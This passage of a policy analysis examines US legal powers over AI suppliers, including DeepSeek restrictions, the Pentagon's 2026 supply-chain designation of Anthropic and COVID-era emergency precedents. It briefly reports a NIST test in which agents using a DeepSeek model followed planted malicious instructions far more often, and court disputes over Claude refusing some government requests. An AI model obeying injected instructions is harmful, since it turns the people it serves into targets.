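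The first final determination, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, took about three years. In 2017 the Homeland Security Department had told federal agencies to stop using Kaspersky's antivirus software, and the episode led Congress to set up a permanent system for excluding risky suppliers from government, as Mayer Brown (2025) recounts. The Justice Department referred Kaspersky to Commerce in 2021. Commerce reached its initial determination in October 2023 and its final one in June 2024, which banned new sales from 20 July and updates from 29 September. Customers could legally keep the software, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Kaspersky closed its American business that summer.

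For cars, Commerce wrote a general rule instead of investigating one company. It asked for comments on 1 March 2024, published a draft in September and announced the final rule on 14 January 2025, ten and a half months after it started. The rule bars passenger cars with certain Chinese or Russian software for wireless connections or automated driving from model year 2027, and the related connectivity hardware from model year 2030. Writing the rule was faster than making the case against Kaspersky, but Commerce gave manufacturers years to adjust. A rule for AI services could copy this approach, probably with a shorter lead time because there would be no assembly lines to redesign.

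Because these rules rest on IEEPA, its exceptions apply to them. Those exceptions hardly mattered for antivirus programs and car software, which do not exist to let people exchange information. They are more likely to matter for a chatbot, which is much closer to TikTok in that respect.

### Banning a Chinese chatbot

DeepSeek, owned by the Hangzhou hedge fund High-Flyer, had the most downloaded app in the United States in late January 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Governments soon began removing it from their own systems. A Pentagon technology agency moved to block it that month, and the Commerce Department told its staff in March not to use the app or website. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices* reports that New York, Virginia and Texas banned it from state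 devices. Congress restricted it on intelligence systems in December.

The Homeland Security Department issued the broadest order on 24 July 2026 and made it public on 19 October. It tells civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. It does not cover the Defense Department, and agencies had 60 days to request exceptions, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*. The department warned that the Chinese government could obtain what officials typed and that the models might contain malware. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and said it ignored understandings between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). On the day of the announcement, the State Department also sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft of AI trade secrets. These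 were a small startup, its investor and related firms, not the makers of widely used models.

None of this stops a private citizen or a company from using DeepSeek. Commerce could try to restrict that use through the ICTS process, and it could easily show that DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, is subject to Chinese jurisdiction. IEEPA's exceptions would be a bigger obstacle, and if the review took as long as the Kaspersky review did, several new generations of models would come out before it ended.

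The 2024 law lets the president designate other apps besides TikTok, but it covers services with more than a million monthly users on which people can post content for others to see. A chatbot that talks to each user separately doesn't clearly qualify. Congress could avoid the exceptions by passing a new statute. Data collection is again the best argument for one, because people tell chatbots a great deal. The bills about DeepSeek have been narrower. One Senate bill, for example, would only remove the app from executive agencies.

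The administration has shown little interest in a general ban. By mid-October, Commerce had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over the alleged copying of American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Such a listing would limit what Americans could send the developer but would not stop them from using its models. In November, officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The plan was meant to discourage reliance on those models without new restrictions, but it was unclear whether it would go further.

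### Why downloadable weights escape

An app ban works because an app depends on a few companies. Apple and Google can remove it from their stores, and American hosting companies can stop serving it. DeepSeek's app also needs DeepSeek's servers, so blocking the connection ends the service.

Downloaded weights keep working without their provider. An American company can run its copy on its own computers, where its prompts need never reach China. Cutting off updates, which drove Kaspersky out of the American market, would achieve little. Legal definitions can also easily miss this kind of use. The Senate bill targets "the DeepSeek application" and successors that High-Flyer or a company it owns develops or provides, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. An American firm's chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights would be hard to fit into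 that definition.

The Homeland Security order goes further, covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. Agencies can enforce it only if suppliers know and disclose what their products contain. For example, the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and a programmer using it would have no obvious way to tell. A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

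Running a Chinese model's weights domestically removes the danger of sending data to China, but other security risks remain. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* describes a test by the US standards agency NIST in which AI agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those using American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. An app ban addresses the data risk but not this vulnerability.

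Commerce could still attempt a ban on using the weights, since the 2019 order covers the "use" of foreign technology as well as its purchase. It would have to find the copies and show that DeepSeek keeps an interest in files it has given away, perhaps through its copyright or licence. A narrower ban on American cloud companies offering Chinese models as a service would be far easier to enforce, because there are few large providers and they know what they sell. However, companies with their own servers could keep running the models.

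### Identifying foreign cloud customers

IEEPA can also apply to foreigners who use American computers. On 29 January 2024 Commerce proposed the cloud rule that Biden's AI order had called for under the 2015 hacking emergency. American cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and ensure that foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with the potential to assist cyberattacks. Biden's AI order set the default threshold for such a model at 10^26 operations, the same as for domestic developers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this use of IEEPA caused much less controversy than the DPA reporting requirement, perhaps because the duty concerned foreigners.

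Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. The revocation removed the instruction about AI training but left in place Trump's order of 19 January 2021, in which he first told Commerce to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Commerce could therefore revive the customer-identification part of the rule without a new order.

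Commerce has since asked for similar information through export controls. Under licence terms from January 2026, chip exporters must submit the final buyer's customer-identification procedures and name its users in places such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The November chip rule added checks on foreign data centres, but neither measure reaches a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The 2024 proposal would have covered that company, because a foreign customer is enough to meet IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest. The proposal would not automatically have stopped the rental, but Commerce would have learned who was training the model.

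## Government contracts as a lever over AI companies

As a customer, the government can refuse to buy from AI companies that won't accept its terms, whereas export controls and emergency powers let it forbid transactions. The Institute for Law & AI counts conditions on federal money among the more promising existing powers for overseeing AI. But the condition that caused the biggest dispute in 2026 required Anthropic to drop its own safety limits. When the company refused, the government tried to exclude it from all federal work.

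### Economy and efficiency

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act, was meant to give the government an economical and efficient system for buying goods and services. It lets the president set the policies he considers necessary to carry it out. Presidents have used it to pursue goals well beyond purchasing, and courts have had to decide the limits of this authority.

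The leading case is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter wanted to slow inflation, so he told agencies to deny large contracts to companies that broke his otherwise voluntary limits on wage and price rises. Trade unions sued, but the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the order because it had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency. Contractors that held down their prices would probably charge the government less over time, even if an agency sometimes had to turn away the lowest bidder.

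This test is lenient. In 2003 the same court let George W. Bush require contractors to put up notices about employees' rights over union dues, though it conceded that the link to efficiency might seem thin. But the president can't use the Act to override another statute. In 1996 the court struck down a Clinton order meant to bar contractors from permanently replacing strikers, because labor law allowed them to do so.

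Biden tested the limits of this power in September 2021, when he ordered contractors to follow federal COVID-19 guidance that required their employees to be vaccinated. The guidance covered even employees who did no government work if they shared a workplace with people who did. The administration argued, much as Carter had, that the government would get its work done faster and more cheaply, because vaccinated workers would miss fewer days. But between August 2022 and January 2023, three federal appeals courts upheld orders blocking the mandate, at least for the states and groups that had sued.

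The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and nearby states, reasoned that the Act is meant to make the government's purchasing system efficient, not its contractors' staff. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, which cover much of the South, thought a president would need clearer authority from Congress to make a medical decision for millions of workers. The administration's reasoning would also let a president forbid contractors' employees to smoke. The Ninth Circuit, in the West, disagreed and upheld the mandate in April 2023. Biden revoked the mandate the next month, which left nothing to decide, and the Ninth Circuit later withdrew its ruling. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement.

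The Procurement Act gives a president a strong legal basis for requiring security tests of any model the government buys, because a buyer may ask whether a product works. A rule that contractors must test every model they train, including those no agency will use, is closer to the contractor vaccine mandate. The government could argue that a developer that loses control of one model is an unreliable supplier of the others. This argument might satisfy the D.C. Circuit's test, but it would probably fail under the Sixth Circuit's reading.

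### What agencies ask of AI suppliers

The AI conditions that agencies now apply mostly concern the product itself. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memos that set requirements for agencies, and agencies pass these requirements on through their contracts.

The memo on using AI, M-25-21, sets rules for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and keep a person overseeing it, so the supplier has to give them enough information to do this. The memo on buying AI, M-25-22, applies to new purchases from the autumn of 2025. It tells agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent, to make sure they can move their data to a competing supplier, and to favor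 American products.

Trump added a political condition in July 2025 with the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", which means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless users can see them. Guidance issued by the budget office that December mainly requires suppliers to provide documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable-use policy, and to give users a way to report bad answers. It does not require them to hand over model weights. A supplier that breaks the terms may have to pay for removing its model. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a distorting ideology, and officials have to judge for themselves what else counts as one.

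On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth directed that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause allowing "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide contracts, proposed a similar clause for the purchases it manages. Such a clause leaves the model unchanged but removes the supplier's right to rule out particular uses by contract. The law becomes the only limit, and a developer may think the law has not caught up with what its model can do.

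### Two laws for excluding a supplier

An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. Two statutes go further and let agencies exclude a supplier on security grounds. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code dates from 2011 and applies only to defense. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed after the Kaspersky affair.

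Both require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, as well as notice to committees in Congress. Otherwise they differ in ways that later decided Anthropic's lawsuits:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The defense secretary or the head of a military department | The head of any executive agency |
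| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance and lets the department limit what it discloses | Normally 30 days to respond, but an agency can act first if the need is urgent |
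| What exclusion covers | Purchases for national security systems | Information technology that the agency buys, directly or through contractors |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit directly |

An exclusion can also affect companies that use the supplier's technology. The law firm Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that section 3252 lets the Pentagon reject bidders whose products include the designated technology. The section does not let officials control what those companies use in their other business.

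Until 2026 this kind of penalty had fallen only on companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version called Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions on use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

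Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged drafts for months. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control and that a mistake could be disastrous. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that the military, not a private company, must decide which lawful uses are safe. At the 24 February meeting where he also threatened to use the DPA, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes the practical case that a military that depends on a model faces uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over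 some lawful uses of it. A commander who has planned around a tool may not be able to replace it during an operation.

Hegseth set a deadline of 5 pm on 27 February. At 3:47 that afternoon, Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it. He signed the formal determination under section 4713 on 3 March, and the Pentagon sent Anthropic notices under both statutes. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

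### The March injunction and the August judgment

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because section 4713 cases go straight to the D.C. Circuit, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains. The company challenged everything else before Judge Rita Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation. GSA put Anthropic back on its government-wide contracts, and the administration appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

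On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, but did not rule on whether the designation was legal. The judges accepted that Anthropic would suffer some harm that money could not repair, but gave more weight to the danger of judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

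Lin issued the final judgment on 27 August. By then the government had produced its records, and its only justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery. The government abandoned that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer "trust" a company that had criticized it in the press. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, telling it "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

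Judge Lin ruled that the three measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government shut it out. She also found that the designation went beyond section 3252, because a supplier bargaining openly over its terms is not an adversary planning sabotage, and because the Pentagon had skipped required steps, including a proper risk assessment by the right official. The National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026) reports that the government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Lin also held that agencies that cut the company off solely because Trump told them to had imposed sanctions without legal authority.

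Anthropic did not win on every point. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. But she refused the government even a brief delay of her judgment, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

### The September ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that stopped it from doing certain tasks, and that this counted as "manipulating" the product. The statute also lists sabotage and malicious changes, but he did not think manipulation had to be malicious. He judged it by its effect on how the product worked, whatever the supplier's motive.

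The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference between the courts. Section 3252 covers only acts by an adversary, while section 4713 covers acts by anyone. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson still dissented on the wording of section 4713, arguing that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. The word "otherwise" gives her reading some support, because a general phrase at the end of a list often takes its meaning from the items before it. Katsas's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "manipulate" more directly, but it could cover almost any AI supplier, because nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

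The courts also took different views of the facts. Lin found that the two limits in Anthropic's Pentagon contracts were only contractual promises, which the company had no technical means to enforce. Katsas focused on what Anthropic could do through training before it delivered a model. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that the majority also relied on the company's ability to supply updates and on cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests. In San Francisco, the government cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts. Lin gave this little weight because Anthropic had worked to fix the problem and nobody at the agency seemed to think the refusals were deliberate.

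Katsas also noted that the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. This is the government's best argument, but it justifies ending Claude's use in weapons better than it justifies banning Claude from all Pentagon work, including office tasks.

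The two courts disagreed about free speech, and the statutes do not account for that. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while Katsas thought the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential. This may be partly because they were judging different measures. Lin reviewed a permanent government-wide ban and an order to contractors to cut all ties, which are hard to explain as a disagreement over a contract. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems and contracts, which a contract dispute explains more easily.

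The courts also treated the missing procedure differently. The Pentagon used the statute's exception for urgent cases to designate Anthropic before hearing its response. The majority thought any shortfall was harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That may well be true, but the process is meant to give a supplier the chance to change the official's mind, so it is an odd reason to excuse a shortfall.

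Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Its petition argues that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A week later, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan from the Biden administration, filed a supporting brief. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and looked for reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The administration opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case raised no question important enough for the full court, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk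 Suit Rehearing Bid*.

The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reported no further action in the San Francisco case after the August judgment. The section 4713 designation is the one that matters for contractors, because the Pentagon can enforce it whatever happens to the other designation.

### How much a developer has to lose

Government contracts provide very little of Anthropic's revenue. Its $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Harris and Cho report that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $14 billion in February 2026 and had passed $47 billion by May, so the agreement came to about 0.7% of revenue at the start of the dispute and 0.2% three months later. Anthropic says in its stock-market prospectus that all its government agency contracts make up under 1% of annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government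 views of its AI could affect business*. Google, OpenAI and other developers of that size could also afford to lose a similar contract.

A developer that sells nothing to the government, directly or through others, can ignore the budget office's memos, the neutrality rule and the "any lawful use" clause. It can train whatever it likes and publish the weights. Contract conditions therefore can't replace a licensing law, because the developer that most needs supervision may be the one that doesn't want federal work. Other powers still apply to such a developer, as the June export order showed.

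The pressure on Anthropic came mostly through its customers. Defense contractors have to find out whether their software contains Claude, and their clients may ask them to certify that it does not. Figma, which makes design software, told investors in May that it had built AI features on Claude for products sold to federal agencies and might lose sales if it could not replace Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others*, 2026). A manufacturer with both military and civilian customers can legally keep using Claude for its civilian work, but it may find it simpler to use one model for everything.

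Anthropic told the courts that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars this way. Its total revenue still more than tripled between February and May. Some of that growth may have come from the dispute, because Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States the day after Trump's post. But some defense contractors did stop using Claude, and total revenue does not show how many business customers stayed away.

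The government can pass an exclusion down to contractors more easily than it can pass down conditions on use. The Pentagon's clause gives its contractors and subcontractors the same freedom as the department when they use the model for Pentagon work, but a developer can still ban surveillance or weapons uses in its agreements with ordinary businesses. The greater effect may be on how developers negotiate. Henderson warned that a contractor would now have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, and the former officials think this will discourage developers from adding safeguards at all. This is a prediction, and developers have other reasons to keep safeguards, such as avoiding lawsuits and public anger. But a company hoping for Pentagon work now has a reason to leave limits on military use out of its first draft contract.

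The government also has less leverage when it wants a particular model. By 1 May, eight other technology companies had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems, so the Pentagon could replace Claude for most purposes. But Lin noted in August that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas.

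## What emergency powers did during COVID-19

In 2020 and 2021, the Trump and Biden administrations used old statutes against the pandemic on a much larger scale than anyone has yet used them on AI. Some of these measures worked within months, but the Supreme Court blocked others.

### Three declarations

Health Secretary Alex Azar declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020. Such a declaration lasts 90 days unless the secretary renews it, and it gives the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) more freedom with its grants, contracts and staff. On 13 March, President Trump declared emergencies under two other laws. His declaration under the National Emergencies Act, combined with Azar's, let HHS waive rules of Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, so that hospitals could, for example, treat patients in temporary buildings. His declaration under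 the Stafford Act, the disaster-relief law, let the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) pay 75% of what states spent on emergency protection.

Most of the measures people remember did not need any of the three declarations. The DPA requires no declaration. The eviction ban and the vaccine mandates rested on ordinary health, labor and insurance statutes, and the early authorization of vaccines needed a separate declaration under the drug laws. A president facing an AI emergency would similarly gain more from finding a statute that covers the problem than from declaring an emergency.

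### Masks, ventilators and the money behind them

Agencies put DPA priority ratings on 73 pandemic contracts and orders between March 2020 and September 2021, according to *COVID-19* (2021), a review by GAO, Congress's auditor. The first ratings were for masks and ventilators, and later ones were for vaccines, treatments and tests. Officials told GAO that by September 2020 they had received nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators on rated contracts, along with about 166.5 million respirators. The ratings eventually covered more than 800 million N95 respirators.

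Using ratings for medicine on this scale was new, but those 73 were a tiny share of the government's total. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025) reports that the agencies it studied placed more than 2.5 million ratings between 2018 and 2024, many of them for military equipment.

A priority rating moves an order ahead of others but does not increase a factory's capacity. In spring 2020, one company used a rated order to get meltblown fabric, the material that filters air in an N95, in time to meet its deadline. But an HHS official told GAO that more than ten companies with ratings were trying to buy the same fabric at once, so officials had to help them find other suppliers. A vaccine maker also warned that the ratings could delay other medicines, such as the seasonal flu vaccine.

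Public and private investment helped raise monthly American production of N95 masks from about 46 million in March 2020 to 281 million by May 2021. Four government-funded projects added more than 50 million a month, at least a fifth of the increase. The Pentagon reported 60 such projects for medical supplies, worth about $3.1 billion. Only six, worth about $200 million, used the DPA's power to subsidise industry, and the rest used other contracting powers.

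Congress provided at least $11 billion, available through 2025, for DPA purchases and similar projects. Representatives of five of the six funded companies that GAO interviewed said the money let them expand faster, and three said they would not have invested without it. The government also had to pay for what it ordered, including about $3 billion for ventilators, according to GAO figures reproduced by the legal-news site JD Supra. The DPA therefore deserves some credit for early deliveries, but much less for the new production lines.

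Few officials knew how to use the Defense Production Act (DPA). FEMA's DPA office had four full-time employees when the pandemic began. It borrowed 26 more, many of whom needed training, and HHS relied on the Pentagon to run its production contracts. FEMA used section 708, the antitrust protection that AI developers might use to coordinate on safety, but it did not have an agreement with medical suppliers until 17 August 2020, five months after Trump's declarations. Officials say they could now set one up more quickly.

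### Operation Warp Speed and emergency authorization

The government launched Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between HHS and the Pentagon, on 15 May 2020. It aimed to deliver 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The first Americans were vaccinated on 14 December, seven months after the launch.

Developers usually finish one phase of human trials before starting the next, and build up production only once they expect a vaccine to succeed. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), companies in the program combined or overlapped trial phases and started large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running. The doses would have been worthless if a vaccine had failed, so the government took on some of the financial risk. It had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020. Its Defense Production Act ratings on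 18 supply contracts helped companies get materials, but representatives of one factory making COVID-19 vaccines said they had waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that usually shipped within a week before the pandemic.

As a last step, the vaccines needed authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which normally has to license a vaccine before anyone can sell it. Once the health secretary has declared a qualifying emergency, the FDA can temporarily authorize an unlicensed product if it may be effective, its known benefits outweigh its known risks and no adequate approved alternative is available. For COVID-19 vaccines the FDA went beyond this minimum and asked for large trials showing safety and effectiveness "in a clear and compelling manner". The two vaccines it authorized in December 2020 were about 95% effective in their trials. The FDA fully licensed the first of them, from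 Pfizer and BioNTech, on 23 August 2021, so emergency authorization brought it to the public up to eight months earlier.

The FDA also made a mistake with the same power. In March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. It withdrew the authorisation in June, after evidence showed the drug was unlikely to work. The statute allowed both decisions, which differed mainly in how much evidence the FDA had demanded.

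Vaccine production still lagged behind development. By 31 January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about 32% of the 200 million they had contracted to supply by the end of March. Fast authorization and priority with suppliers could not make up for a shortage of factories and trained staff.

### The eviction ban

In March 2020, Congress banned some evictions for 120 days, and it let the ban lapse in July. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then issued its own ban, which took effect on 4 September, according to the law firm Jackson & Campbell. It covered all rented homes in the country, though tenants had to declare financial need. Landlords who broke it risked a year in jail.

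The CDC based its eviction moratorium on section 361(a) of the Public Health Service Act of 1944. The section lets the agency make rules it judges necessary to stop disease spreading between states, and mentions inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and "other measures". The CDC argued that evicted tenants would move, some to other states, and take the virus with them.

The CDC's eviction ban ran for 331 days, until 31 July 2021. Congress extended it by statute for one of those months. Three days after it expired, the CDC imposed a slightly narrower version, which the Supreme Court ended on 26 August by six votes to three. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the majority read the list of measures in the public health law the CDC relied on as a guide to the kind of action Congress intended. They reasoned that fumigation, one of the listed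 measures, attacks the disease directly, whereas an eviction might spread it only if a tenant moved to another state while infected. They also wanted clearer authorization from Congress for a rule covering at least 80% of the country, and asked whether the CDC's reading of the law would also let it order free grocery deliveries to the sick.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, gave the phrase "other measures" its plain meaning. He pointed out that the same section lets the CDC impose quarantines, which restrict people more than a limit on evictions does, and that Congress had extended the ban without objecting to the CDC's reading. His argument about the text is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the majority's question about grocery deliveries very well.

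A trial judge had already found the ban unlawful on 5 May, but she suspended her ruling during the appeal. In June Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed that the CDC had exceeded its authority, but he cast a deciding vote to leave the ban in place because it was due to expire within weeks. Tenants kept their protection, and many landlords went unpaid, for most of the sixteen weeks after the government first lost.

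### Two vaccine rules, one day in court

On 9 September 2021 Biden announced a plan to make more Americans get vaccinated. It included the mandate for federal contractors, which several appeals courts later blocked, and two rules that reached the Supreme Court together. Agencies published both rules on 5 November, nearly two months after the announcement, even though they skipped the usual public comment period.

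The workplace rule, from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), required employers with at least 100 workers to mandate either vaccination or weekly tests and masks. It covered about 84 million people. OSHA issued it as an "emergency temporary standard," which its 1970 founding statute allows when employees face a grave danger at work. Before the pandemic, OSHA had used this power only nine times, and courts had fully upheld just one of the six standards that were challenged.

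A federal appeals court blocked the workplace rule the day after publication (Hecker, Clark and colleagues, 2022). Another appeals court revived it on 17 December, and the Supreme Court blocked it again on 13 January 2022, so it was in force for about four weeks in all. OSHA had promised not to penalise anyone before 10 January, so it could have enforced the rule for only three days.

Six justices held in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022) that OSHA may regulate dangers of the job, but that people also face COVID-19 at home, at school and at sporting events. They objected that OSHA's emergency vaccination and testing rule treated lifeguards the same as medics, and said OSHA could still regulate workplaces with a special risk, such as crowded ones. The three dissenters said the statute does not limit OSHA to dangers found only at work. According to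 OSHA's *COVID-19 Vaccination and Testing; Emergency Temporary Standard* (2022), the agency withdrew the emergency rule on 26 January but kept it as an ordinary proposal.

The second rule covered staff at health facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money, with medical and religious exemptions. It applied to about 76,000 facilities and more than 17 million workers, according to AJMC, a journal on managed health care. Two trial judges had blocked it, but the Supreme Court let it take effect by five votes to four on the same day that it stopped the workplace rule. The rule relied on section 1302(a) of title 42, which allows rules necessary for the efficient administration of the health secretary's functions. Those functions include making sure that providers protect their patients, according to Justia's *Biden v. Missouri* (2022). HHS repealed the rule effective 4 August 2023, about nineteen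 months after the ruling.

Section 1302(a) is no more specific about vaccines than the other two statutes. But hospitals had long followed detailed federal rules on infection control as a condition of being paid, and the vaccine requirement was another condition from the same agency to protect patients from infection. The four dissenters still thought Congress had not clearly given HHS this power.

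### How the emergencies ended

The national emergency ended on 10 April 2023, when Biden signed Congress's resolution terminating it, a month before he had planned to end it himself. The public health emergency expired on 11 May, more than three years after Azar declared it, and FEMA closed its COVID-19 disaster period the same day. Vaccines and tests with emergency authorization stayed on the market because the separate declaration under the drug laws was still in force.

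### How far the comparison with AI goes

People could see the harm from COVID-19, and Congress provided money within weeks. By early February 2021, the virus had killed about 449,000 Americans. The harms from AI that worry officials most are still largely predictions, although the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were real. The Supreme Court majority accepted that the public had a strong interest in fighting the virus but still ruled against the CDC's eviction ban. It cited the 1952 steel seizure case, in which the government had also pleaded a national catastrophe. A disaster caused by AI might therefore do more to persuade Congress to act than to persuade a court that an old statute gives the government enough authority.

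The FDA also had scientists whose job is to review trials, and a law that required companies to submit the data. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, however, depends on developers to give it access voluntarily. Emergency authorization was quick partly because it relaxed an existing ban. No American law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so officials would first have to create a ban, as Commerce tried to do with its June 2026 export order.

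Most of the pandemic successes involved making more of something. The Institute for Law & AI notes that agencies used priority orders to stimulate production, never to prevent or regulate it, and concludes that very aggressive uses of the DPA are unlikely even in a severe emergency. In at least one exception to this pattern, FEMA cited the DPA's allocation power in April 2020 to bar exports of certain masks and gloves without its approval. Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in 2026 also suggests that officials have become bolder, though he did not carry it out. If Congress paid for it, a government could copy Warp Speed fairly closely to get more secure data centers or better defenses against hacking. The eviction ban is a more useful precedent for slowing a training run.

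People who want the government to act quickly on AI can take some encouragement from the health-worker rule, which restricted people and was upheld in court. Its closest AI equivalent would be a safety condition on models that hospitals or agencies buy with federal money, enforced by an agency that already inspects those buyers.

Legal scholars drew a gloomier lesson from the two vaccine rulings. *The US Supreme Court's Rulings*, a Georgetown Law faculty paper, warned that the Court might have severely limited what federal agencies can do about public health. Alan Hyde, in *US Employers Can't Be Required to Test or Vaccinate for Covid*, expected future health, safety and environmental rules to meet the same resistance. *Critics of the SCOTUS Decision Against the CDC's Eviction Moratorium*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, defended the eviction ruling because it protected the rule of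 law, which the ruling's critics might one day need themselves. None of these pieces was about AI, but a company that received an order like the one Commerce sent Anthropic would probably agree with *Reason*'s argument.

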